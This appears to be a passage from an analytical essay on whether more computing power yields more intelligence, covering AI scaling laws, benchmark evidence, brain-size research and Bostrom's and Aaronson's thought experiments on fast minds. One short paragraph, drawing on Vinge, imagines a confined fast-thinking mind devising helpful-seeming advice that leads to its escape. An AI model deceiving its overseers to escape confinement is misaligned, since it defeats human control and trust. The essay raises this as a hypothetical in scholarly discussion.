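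Halving the loss takes a million times as much computing power under Kaplan's formula and 90 times as much under Hoffmann's, but much of the difference comes from what is being halved. Kaplan's formula halves the total loss. Hoffmann's has a floor of 1.69, so only the loss above that floor can be halved. Under Hoffmann's formula, a model with a loss of 2.0 can never reach 1.0, but it can still lose half of the 0.31 above the floor. The floor is a limit on how predictable text is, and it does not show how capable a model close to it would be.

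The two teams also disagreed about how to use a growing computing budget, with Kaplan's recipe putting more of it into model size and Hoffmann's putting more into data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the recipes are about equally efficient at the scales Kaplan's team tested. The benefit of switching to Hoffmann's grows at larger scales, but stays below tenfold over much of the range that developers use today. This estimate assumes that developers followed Kaplan's recipe before 2022. A developer who extrapolated from small experiments would have missed the difference. Genewein and colleagues likewise trust scaling laws only over a limited range beyond the data, and note cases in which the simple formulas fail.

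These laws are strong evidence for the weak version, at least for prediction. They provide much less evidence about the other versions, because they describe a model's loss, and people want language models for the tasks they can do.

### Small falls in loss and sudden abilities

Suppose a model must get all 50 tokens of an answer right. If its loss on each token is L, its chance of doing so is e^(−50L).

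| Loss per token | Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 8% |
| 0.025 | 97.5% | 29% |
| 0.0125 | 99% | 54% |

A slight improvement in a good model's accuracy on individual tokens can raise its accuracy on whole answers from almost zero to more than half.

If the loss on these tokens fell only as fast as in Kaplan's formula, each row would take a million times the compute of the row above. But the loss on one kind of text can fall much faster without changing the average much. Suppose one token in a hundred requires arithmetic, and the model's loss on those tokens drops from 3 to 0.3, raising the probability it gives the correct token from 5% to 74%. If its overall loss was 2.0, this improvement lowers the average by 0.027, or less than 1.5%.

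In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because the small models' results didn't predict them. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing marking, as in the right-hand column of the table. When they gave partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

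The reply established that a jump on a graph is not enough to show a jump inside the model. The jumps still matter, because all-or-nothing marking is often appropriate. A proof with one false step is not a proof, and most computer programs with one wrong line do not run. Forecasters also cannot predict from a smooth loss curve alone when a particular task will become possible. They need to know how success on the task depends on loss, and they often learn this only afterwards. The threshold version of the scaling thesis is therefore defensible if a threshold means the point at which a system becomes useful for something. If it means a new kind of thought inside the machine, benchmark curves cannot confirm or refute the thesis, because a smooth average may consist of many small jumps at different scales.

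Sceptics have also cited this smoothness as evidence. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that loss has followed a predictable curve over more than six orders of magnitude of compute, with no inflection point of the kind a self-improving machine would produce. But El Louadi calculated the curve on his graph by putting the historical growth in compute into Kaplan's power law, not by plotting measured losses, so it would have been smooth however well the models had performed.

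### Separating compute from algorithms and data

The closest equivalent to an Elo rating for general models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) fits the index to the logarithm of training compute across many models and finds that it rises by about 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute. This gain has looked roughly constant over many orders of magnitude, with no clear sign that it is shrinking.

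That slope probably overstates the effect of compute alone. Later models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line drawn through models of different years includes the effect of both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the study behind the index, avoids this by comparing models within a family, where the developer used the same algorithms and data at several sizes. In three families of Meta's LLaMA models, it finds an average gain of 0.39 units on its original scale for each tenfold increase in compute, which converts very roughly to between 9 and 11 ECI points.

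The best models improved by 0.55 units a year. By the same method, 4.5-fold annual growth in compute would account for about 0.25 units of that at the average slope, leaving about 0.3 units, or a little over half, for better algorithms. The average slope may well be wrong, since each of the three families contains only four models, and the newest family has a much flatter slope than the others. Across the whole range of slopes, algorithms could have added anything from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

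Other estimates of the software share disagree even more, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed and finds that algorithms became only about 1.6 times as efficient each year. MIRI estimates a 16- to 60-fold gain each year for developers catching up with a level that others have already reached, and its estimate also includes everything developers do after the main training run. A developer catching up with last year's best model can benefit from better data and from that model's example, so both estimates could be right.

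One estimate held that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but direct tests of particular inventions have so far found too little to explain that gain. When Gundlach and colleagues later removed key inventions one at a time in small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, and other inventions from the literature added less than another tenfold. They attribute much of the rest to gains that appear only at large scale.

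Data is the hardest input to separate from the others. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most apparent algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of web text and expensive collections of practice problems. If so, a developer with unlimited chips but last decade's data would produce models well short of today's, which counts against the sufficiency version.

The index has known weaknesses. *Frontier Lag* (2026) warns that it can understate the differences between the strongest models, and that developers know which benchmarks it includes when they train their models. A model that specialises in one field may also get a low score despite being very good in that field.

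### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Comparing two OpenAI models suggests that progress does not come only from scaling. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on the original scale of the index and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap as large as a typical year of progress. OpenAI has not published how much training compute either model used, but Epoch AI think it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more. At the average LLaMA slope, a developer who relied on compute alone would have needed about 28 times as much to close the gap. The slopes of the individual families give estimates from 16 to 106 times.

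This doesn't mean that scaling failed with GPT-4.5. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of each other, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute. GPT-4.5, with about ten times the compute of GPT-4, did as well as this trend predicted or slightly better. On the index, it scored 0.49 units above GPT-4's 1.60, more than the 0.39 expected from ten times the compute.

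GPT-4.5 was disappointing because it came nearly two years after the earlier model. At 0.3 units a year, better algorithms should have added more than half a unit on top of the gain from compute, but GPT-4.5 shows little of that extra improvement. Epoch AI analyst Josh You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he thinks OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

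GPT-5 differed from earlier models in how it used compute in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most developers used to spend about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training, the prediction stage, as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, which made additional post-training much more valuable. Developers could then get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training match the performance that previously took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

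OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the computing power for experiments and enough problems to train on, while facing pressure from competitors to release something.

The case counts against the sufficiency version, since OpenAI surpassed its own larger model by using a new method. It does not affect the weak version, which compares a given algorithm with itself on more hardware. The saving in computing power also applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more computing power to develop than GPT-4.5 once the experiments are included. Access to large amounts of computing power may have helped OpenAI find the method that reduced the need for it in the final run. It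 is also unclear which compute to count. If a large model writes training text for a small one, some of the large model's compute arguably belongs in the small model's total.

GPT-5 was an extreme example of a wider pattern, in which the biggest models were often not the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, but most of the leading models were trained with less than three times as much compute as GPT-4.

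Epoch AI did not expect this to last. If post-training starts with a hundredth of the compute used for pre-training and grows tenfold every four months, it matches pre-training after eight months, and further growth then requires more total compute. Epoch therefore forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders will struggle to check this forecast because, as Cunningham and colleagues complain, there is little good data on training compute for any model since 2024.

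### A predicted wall

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion from a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning across many academic subjects. Shukla treats a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI. His curve of accuracy against training compute reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ FLOP and then flattens towards 95%. Going from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times the compute. Beyond 10²⁷ FLOP, a further tenfold increase adds less than one percentage point.

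Scores on any fixed test level off near the maximum, so the flattening was almost certain whichever models were compared. A model that goes from 90% to 95% gains five points but halves its error rate, and 5.6 times the compute is not excessive for that improvement.

The fit is also weaker than it looks. Shukla anchors his S-shaped curve to just two models, Llama 3 70B and a version of Claude, and takes its steepness from Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34, which applies to the number of parameters. The exponent for compute is about 0.15. Shukla reports that several other families of curves gave similar results at high compute, but these are not independent checks because they share the same two anchors and the same exponent.

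El Louadi makes a similar argument with MMLU, an older version of the test. The yearly gain in scores fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025, while annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. Here too, scores were approaching the maximum, which left less room for improvement.

Results since then do not appear to have levelled off. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones, has kept rising in a straight line. Genewein and colleagues mention systems that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. A model's last few points of improvement on MMLU-Pro would not have predicted these achievements.

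Shukla's main practical claim is that scale alone will not lead to AGI. These results do not refute that claim, but his curve is not a good reason to believe it. He expects further progress from better post-training, more efficient designs and more thinking time per question, and at least some recent progress came from these sources.

### Computing power spent on answering

A trained model can also use more compute on each problem by searching further ahead, writing out a longer chain of reasoning, or making many attempts and keeping the best one.

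Jones measured the trade-off between training compute and search during the game in Hex. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. This surprised him, because he had expected that improving play through search would take much less compute than improving it through training. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to prepare the player for all of them. As any one player searched more, its performance followed an S-shaped curve and eventually stopped improving. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to some of these results and used it to predict the rest accurately, so diminishing returns to search can be quite regular.

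Repeated attempts follow simple arithmetic. If a model solves a problem in a fraction *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a hard mathematical problem in 2% of attempts, each with the same fixed computing budget, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 64% with 50 attempts and 99% with 230. A laboratory that announces that its model solved the problem and a tester who reports a 2% success rate may therefore be describing the same system. To judge such an announcement, readers need to know how many attempts the laboratory made.

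The same arithmetic can produce logarithmic returns. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of solving each of ten problems on a single attempt, a one in a hundred chance for each of another ten, a one in a thousand chance for each of the next ten, and so on. Each tenfold increase in attempts then brings roughly ten more problems within reach, because each batch takes ten times as many attempts as the one before. If *p* is zero for a problem, no number of attempts will solve it.

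Repeated attempts also require a way to recognise the right answer. Mathematics suits them unusually well because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Genewein and colleagues cite a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an OpenAI system, many with proofs in Lean. By contrast, if a person has to read 50 business plans to find the good one, most of the reading time goes to the 49 bad ones.

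There is less agreement about the gains from longer reasoning. El Louadi, citing OpenAI's technical reports, claims that the gains of the company's reasoning models o1 and o3 stopped after two to four additional steps. Developers have since acted as if the gains continue well beyond that. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But this growth could come from staff giving the models more jobs rather than from each job benefiting from longer reasoning.

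Cunningham and colleagues also provide a way to estimate how much inference compute extra training compute can replace in general models. They treat the research work that AI systems can do as the quantity of inference compute multiplied by a quality factor that rises with the ECI. Older estimates of how developers can trade training against inference imply that one more ECI point is equivalent to between 16% and 35% more inference compute. If ten times the training compute adds 15 points, that increase is equivalent to multiplying inference compute by between 9 and 90. Jones's factor of 15 for Hex lies inside that range. With the flatter slope from the LLaMA families, the range becomes 4 to 30.

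This is the most favourable evidence here for the proportional version. If a model with ten times the training compute can replace ten times as many copies of its predecessor, its output has grown in proportion to its compute, even though its index score has risen by only a few points. But the estimate combines two studies with different tasks and different generations of models, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it out of date. It also assumes that more copies of a weaker model can always make up for its lower quality. That may be reasonable for routine programming, where the weaker model usually succeeds eventually, but it is false for any problem the weaker model cannot solve at all.

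## What brain size tells us about intelligence

Brains are the only case, apart from computers, in which general intelligence and the size of its hardware have both varied. Mammal brains range from 0.6 g in a mouse to between 5 and 10 kg in some whales, but the species also differ in many other ways. People's brains share nearly the same design, but they vary so little in volume that comparing them can only show the effects of small changes in size.

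### Elephants, whales and apes

An average human brain has a volume of about 1,300 cubic centimetres, between three and four times that of a chimpanzee's, which is about 400. But an elephant's brain is about three times as large as ours. If brain size is the reason people are more intelligent than chimpanzees, we need another reason why elephants are not more intelligent than people.

One answer is that a brain's weight is a poor guide to how many neurons it has. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a quick way to count them. Researchers grind brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, then count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope, using a stain to identify those from neurons. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that, by this method, the brain of one adult male African elephant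 had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human's. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the folded outer part that matters most for reasoning and planning, weighed twice as much as a human's but had only a third as many neurons.

In most mammals, brains with more neurons also have larger, more widely spaced neurons. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) describe this with a power law in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. Outside the primates, brain mass rises with the number of neurons to the power 1.29, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 20 times as heavy. In primates the power is 1.13, so the same increase makes the brain only about 13 times as heavy. Extending the non-primate rule to a human's 86 billion neurons gives a brain of roughly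 6 to 8 kg.

The human brain follows the primate rule. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, from the same laboratory, it has the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and its cortex and other parts are in the usual primate proportions. On this view, it is unusual among primates only in how many neurons it has. Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as gorillas and orangutans, which have the next largest brains among primates. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is presumably wider, because chimpanzees have smaller brains than gorillas.

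Whales are a harder test, because researchers' estimates of their cortical neuron counts differ by a factor of more than ten. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that long-finned pilot whales have 37.2 billion cortical neurons, almost twice the human number. They counted about 200 neurons per animal in thin sections of tissue from ten animals, then scaled up the results. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suspect that this method samples too little tissue, and some of them had earlier predicted only about 3 billion for the pilot whale. Avelino-de-Souza's team ground up half the brain of a minke whale and estimated 3.2 billion cortical neurons for the whole brain. An earlier estimate for the same species, based on counting cells in thin sections, was 12.8 billion.

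| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | about 0.5 kg | about 30 billion | about 8 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion (older method: 12.8 billion) |
| Pilot whale | 3.1 to 4.6 kg | no figure | 37.2 billion (older method) |

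I find the lower counts more convincing because they fit the pattern in the whales' closest relatives on land, but they come from a single whale of a different species. Raw brain size fails as a measure of intelligence whichever count is right, and, as Mortensen and colleagues point out, the number of cortical neurons also fails if their higher count is right.

Adjusting brain size for body size does not make it a reliable measure of intelligence. The encephalisation quotient compares an animal's brain mass with the average for mammals of its body mass. People score 7 or 8, far above every other species, which made the quotient popular. But the African elephant scores 1.3, about the same as a camel or a squirrel, although elephants behave far more flexibly. Capuchin monkeys also score higher than great apes, although great apes are better at solving problems.

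Even if the number of cortical neurons tracks intelligence across species, we cannot use the comparison to calculate how much intelligence increases with more neurons. No IQ test works across species, and *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* warns against calling large-brained species uniformly "more intelligent". Humans also have language, skilled hands and a long childhood, so we cannot isolate the effect of their additional neurons.

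### Brain volume and test scores

*Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined brain scans and test scores from more than 26,000 people in 194 groups. In healthy people, the correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.24. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in IQ that brain volume accounts for, which is about 6%.

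Other researchers had put the correlation as high as 0.40. Pietschnig and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with every reasonable choice of studies and statistical methods. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and most were close to 0.24. They think even 0.24 is somewhat too high, because researchers were more likely to publish strong correlations and because early, small studies gave the largest ones. The first MRI study, in 1991, reported 0.51.

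Poor tests, by contrast, lower the measured correlation between brain size and intelligence. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used data from a large British medical study in which 18,426 people aged 44 to 81 had a brain scan and took at least one cognitive test. Earlier analyses of the same project used a two-minute reasoning test and found correlations of 0.18 and 0.19. When Cox and colleagues combined four tests into one measure of general intelligence, the correlation rose to 0.276, which means that brain size accounted for 7.6% of the variation in that measure.

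This share is small partly because people's brains are similar in size. If everyone's brain had exactly the same volume, volume would explain none of the variation in IQ, even if doubling it would greatly raise anyone's IQ. In the UK Biobank sample, the standard deviation of brain volume was about 9.5% of the average. At a correlation of 0.276, one standard deviation of volume goes with 0.276 × 15 = 4.1 IQ points, so a brain that is 10% larger goes with an IQ four or five points higher. We can't test whether this trend continues up to a brain twice as large, because that is more than ten standard deviations above the average and nobody has a brain that size.

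The comparison between men and women is a reason to be cautious about such extensions. Men's brains are on average about 1.4 standard deviations larger than women's. If the same relationship between brain size and intelligence held between the sexes, men would score nearly six IQ points higher on average, but Cox and colleagues cite studies that find little or no difference. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of the brain's structure and connections compensate for the difference in size.

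Brain size and intelligence might also be correlated because something else, such as good childhood nutrition, increases both. Comparing siblings removes many such explanations, since siblings grow up in the same home. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher on intelligence tests. The correlation within families was 0.18 in a sample of 1,022 people, after adjusting for measurement error. It was 0.19 in a second sample of 2,698 people, whose brain size was estimated from head circumference instead of scans. Earlier studies with fewer than 100 people had missed the effect.

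Genetic evidence can help show which way the causation runs. If larger brains raise intelligence, any genetic variant that enlarges the brain should also tend to raise IQ. But a variant that raises IQ need not enlarge the brain, because it can work in other ways, perhaps by improving the connections between neurons. Lee and Morris (2025) describe results that fit this pattern. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2020) identified 24 sites in the genome with a clear effect on brain volume, and all 24 affected IQ in the same direction. Of 243 sites with a clear effect on IQ, only 151 (62%) affected brain volume in the same direction, compared with the roughly half expected by chance.

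Lee and Morris conclude that the link is probably causal. They add that the pattern weakens as larger studies identify more sites, and that volume may be a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions. So extra brain tissue probably makes people slightly more intelligent, which supports the weak version of the scaling thesis. But people with brains of the same size still differ in IQ almost as much as people in general.

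### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that the fossil record of brain size in our lineage shows no steeply diminishing returns, either to larger brains or to better algorithms. Brain size increased about fourfold over some five million years between *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, and modern humans. Yudkowsky argues that the increase might have been a hundredfold if each further step in intelligence had required exponentially more brain, as his opponents claim machine intelligence will require exponentially more hardware.

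Progress also did not slow down. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and a graph of brain size over time looks straight or curves slightly upwards. Natural selection achieved this with random mutations and no foresight. Yudkowsky thinks researchers who understand what they are changing should do at least as well.

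Yudkowsky also uses an economic argument to infer that better algorithms made additional neurons more valuable to our ancestors. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19% of the energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking brought hardly any benefit, the brain should shrink and the saved energy should go to something else, such as the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

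Part of this argument depends on how we measure intelligence. A fourfold increase is only two doublings, so under a strictly logarithmic law, our ancestors' extra hardware would have raised intelligence by two equal steps. Human evolution does not refute such a law. If hardware accounts for most of the gain, two steps were enough to get from making stone tools to building spacecraft.

But Yudkowsky thinks the differences between people and chimpanzees are almost certainly mostly in the brain's algorithms rather than its hardware. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough to produce human intelligence, it should not have taken five million years to evolve. He concludes that we can learn very little from the evolutionary record about what a larger brain would do with the same algorithms.

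Anatomists give some support to the opposite view. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* describes few qualitative differences in anatomy between human brains and those of other primates. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution* explains our brain's size and structure mainly by fetal growth rates that continue into infancy, after changes in a few genetic regulators. On the other side, the anthropologist Ralph Holloway says in *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* that reorganisation was at least as important as growth. Anatomy cannot settle this alone, since two brains with the same layout can differ in how their neurons connect and learn, just as two identical computers can run different programs. (The physicist David Deutsch takes the software view so far as to think that an ape's brain might run a human mind if someone could program it.)

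The two views have opposite implications for machines. If a human brain is essentially an ape's brain with three times the neurons, a modest increase in hardware brought an enormous gain in ability, but if the difference lies in the algorithms, that gain is mainly evidence of what better design can do.

### Objections from selection, culture and individual differences

Yudkowsky treats the steady growth of brains as evidence of steady returns, but selection on brains may have become much stronger. Once early humans competed mainly by outwitting each other, clever individuals may have had a far greater advantage. In that case, each gain took more selection than the last, and returns were diminishing even though brains grew steadily.

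He replies with the mathematics of evolution. A mutation that raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*) ÷ *s* generations to do so. In a population of half a million, a mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. If later improvements to the brain had given smaller and smaller advantages, most of them would have died out and progress would have stalled.

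This shows that the reproductive benefits of intelligence did not collapse, but it does not show the same for intelligence itself, because a tiny advantage over rivals can bring a large reward. Yudkowsky accepts this for sexual selection, where everyone might want the partner who seems even slightly cleverer. The same reasoning applies to any contest for status or food within a group, so I think his reply is weaker than he suggests.

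Food is another difficulty for the economic argument. Brains will grow if extra neurons become more valuable, but also if neurons become easier to feed. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* reports that *Homo erectus* began to use fire about 1.5 million years ago, and that cooked food yields more calories than raw food. Some of the growth may therefore be due to a better diet rather than better algorithms. A shortage of food could also explain why the growth took so long, which would weaken Yudkowsky's case that algorithms were the main obstacle.

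It is also unclear how much of human achievement to credit to larger brains. People went to the moon and chimpanzees did not, but no single person could have done it alone, and much of the difference comes from language and from knowledge accumulated over generations. If learning to share knowledge was a threshold that our ancestors crossed once, larger brains will not bring the same gain again. Yudkowsky doubts that we are far past this threshold, since people cannot copy skills directly from one brain to another. He also points out that the printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing. Both points concern better communication, so they do not support the case for bigger brains.

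Differences between individuals are the clearest evidence that intelligence depends on more than hardware. The mathematician John von Neumann was by many accounts the cleverest person of his time, and his scientific output was far more than twice that of an average person. Yet, as Yudkowsky says, his brain does not seem to have been even twice the average size, so what made him exceptional was mostly something other than brain volume. Some people have brains 25% larger than average without being superintelligent, so an increase of that size is not enough to produce superintelligence.

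Finally, we would find that evolution had produced human-level intelligence on our planet however unlikely that was, because nobody on a planet where evolution stopped at chimpanzee-level intelligence could study the question.

### Constraints on brains that chips escape

Brains may have stopped growing for reasons unrelated to the benefits of greater intelligence. A human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or roughly 20 watts for someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day. Energy use rises in proportion to the number of neurons. A gorilla already has to eat for about eight hours a day, and its brain would use almost three times as much energy if it had as many neurons as a human brain. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* suggests a similar drawback for dolphins, whose neuron-rich brains may prevent them from diving for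 as long as other toothed whales.

Computers largely escape this constraint. An animal's brain can use only as much energy as its body can supply, while a data centre can draw millions of times as much power as a brain if someone pays for the electricity.

Birth limits the size of human brains but not of computer chips. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, which could explain why evolution never produced people with heads three times as large, even if such people would have been superintelligent. But Yudkowsky doubts that we are at the limit. Some people with unusually large heads were born without harming their mothers, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. Recent selection for larger brains was therefore probably weak. Perhaps extra neurons added little intelligence, or extra intelligence did not lead to more surviving children (von Neumann, for example,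 had one child).

Wiring, however, is a problem for computers as well as brains. If every neuron connected to every other, doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the number of connections. Larger brains must therefore leave more pairs of neurons unconnected, and the neurobiologist Jon Kaas says in *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* that they need to reorganise their wiring. The distances between neurons also grow. Human cortex has about 80,000 neurons beneath each square millimetre of its surface, compared with fewer than 11,000 in an elephant, so an elephant's signals must travel further to reach the same number of cells. Signals travel much faster in computers than in nerves, but when a model runs on thousands of chips, the chips still spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

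### From brains to machines

Comparing species is like fitting a trend to AI models from different years, because size and design changed together. Comparing people is more like comparing models from one family, as the study of Meta's LLaMA models did. But some LLaMA models are many times as large as others, while human brains differ in size by a few tens of per cent at most.

Brain volume is also more like a model's size than its training compute. Developers usually train a larger model on more text, but a person with a larger brain does not get a longer childhood to learn in. The correlation of 0.24 might therefore understate how much extra hardware can increase intelligence when experience grows with it.

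The human brain still shows that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts in a volume of little more than a litre, so human-level intelligence does not inherently require more hardware than engineers could build. Brains also show that a modest difference in hardware can accompany a large practical difference in ability. The elephant brain shows that a large amount of hardware is not enough if most of it does a different job, which counts against the simplest form of the claim that more computing power is sufficient for general intelligence.

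Brain size offers little support for the claim that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. No species' brain has grown a thousandfold while keeping the same design, and although a 10% larger brain goes with four or five more IQ points, that rate can't be applied to machines. The end of brain growth in our ancestors is equally weak evidence of a ceiling on machine intelligence. The need for food, the difficulty of birth, or effects on the number of surviving children could each have stopped that growth even if larger brains were still more intelligent.

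## Speed, memory and quality of thought

Engineers can make a machine run the same mind much faster, which evolution could never do with a brain. Whether the added speed makes the mind more intelligent depends on how intelligence is measured, but it clearly lets the mind do more in a given time.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes three ways in which a mind could far exceed ours. A guide for a reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 5*, summarises them:

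- A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation.
- A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster than a person.

Bostrom expects machines to have a huge advantage in speed. Their components are about ten million times as fast as neurons and can signal to one another about two million times as fast. These figures are for individual components, and a whole simulated brain could easily run slower than a real one. A brain's neurons all work at once, while a computer with far fewer processors has to do the work of many neurons in turn.

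The outside world would seem almost still to a mind that ran a thousand times as fast as ours. A sentence that takes five seconds to say would seem to last nearly an hour and a half. Bostrom suggests that such a mind might cope by having a tiny body or living in a virtual world.

The distinction between speed and quality depends on the words "in practice". If a proof would take a person a thousand years to find, no person can find it in practice. A mind that finds it in one year only because it thinks faster would then count as a quality superintelligence.

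### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, imagines running a dog's mind very fast and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it would not, because if a dog makes no progress towards algebra in a day, a century of such days will not produce any.

Vinge uses the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-level mind that runs faster. Strong superhumanity would be something more, but he finds it hard to describe. He adds that a dog's mind might do better at high speed if someone had cleverly rewired it first.

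Even the weak kind could be formidable. A prisoner who thinks a million times as fast as the jailers would have about 57,000 years of thinking time in three weeks to devise advice that looks helpful but leads to an escape. Vinge therefore doubts that anyone could confine such a mind for long, though he also thinks it would probably burn out within a few weeks.

*Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997), however, describes a way to get genius out of twenty poodles. Trainers teach the dogs to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw. Engineers then copy the dogs' brains into a computer, where the virtual dogs run up and down a long tape holding a program that simulates the brain of a human genius. The dogs carry out the program's simple instructions. The answer that most of them give counts as the output, and any dog that gives a different one gets a virtual electric shock.

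Together, the poodles form a Turing machine, the mathematician Alan Turing's model of a computer. It reads and writes one symbol at a time according to fixed rules, and with enough tape and time it can run any program a computer can run. The voting keeps it accurate. If each dog independently makes a mistake on one step in a hundred, half the pack or more will be wrong on only about two steps in 10¹⁵.

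If simulating one second of a brain's activity took 10¹⁵ steps, a figure chosen only for illustration, the dogs would need about 32 million years at one step a second to produce one second of the genius's thought. To address this slowness, Bostrom runs the dogs on a "Jupiter brain", a computer the size of a giant planet.

None of the poodles understands anything the genius thinks. Together they still produce a genius's thoughts, because they are running the program on the tape, as very slow chips would. A dog's own mind on fast hardware would produce only a great deal of dog thought. The program determines the kind of thinking, and the hardware determines how long it takes and whether there is enough memory for it.

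This limits another of Bostrom's claims. He says that the three forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", because each is good at different tasks, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. The claim about indirect reach holds only for minds that can already do research. A fast human-level mind could spend its extra centuries designing a better mind, but a fast dog could not.

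### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times as fast. Given what Einstein knew about physics in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. (A year of Einstein's work would take it about nine hours, and ten years would take less than four days.) In one calendar year it could do a thousand years of thinking with Einstein's mind at its peak.

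Aaronson imagines sped-up simulations of Einstein, von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He thinks they would quickly become the main intellectual force on Earth. He chose the example because it assumes little. If the brain is a kind of computer, a simulation of Einstein is possible in principle, and so is a faster one.

His opponent, the psychologist Steven Pinker, replied that scientists also have to wait for data. Particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials don't produce data any faster when scientists think faster. Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915, but astronomers didn't measure the bending of starlight it predicts until the eclipse of May 1919. The fast Einstein would have waited about 3,500 subjective years for that measurement.

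How much this matters depends on how much of a project consists of waiting. If waiting takes up a fraction *w* of the time and thinking takes up the rest, a thousandfold gain in thinking speed makes the whole project faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ 1,000).

If thinking becomes a thousand times faster but waiting takes as long as before, a project that was half waiting finishes only about twice as fast. If waiting took up a tenth of the time, the project finishes about ten times as fast, and if it took up 1%, about 91 times. Pure mathematics involves almost no waiting, so nearly the full thousandfold speedup could apply there.

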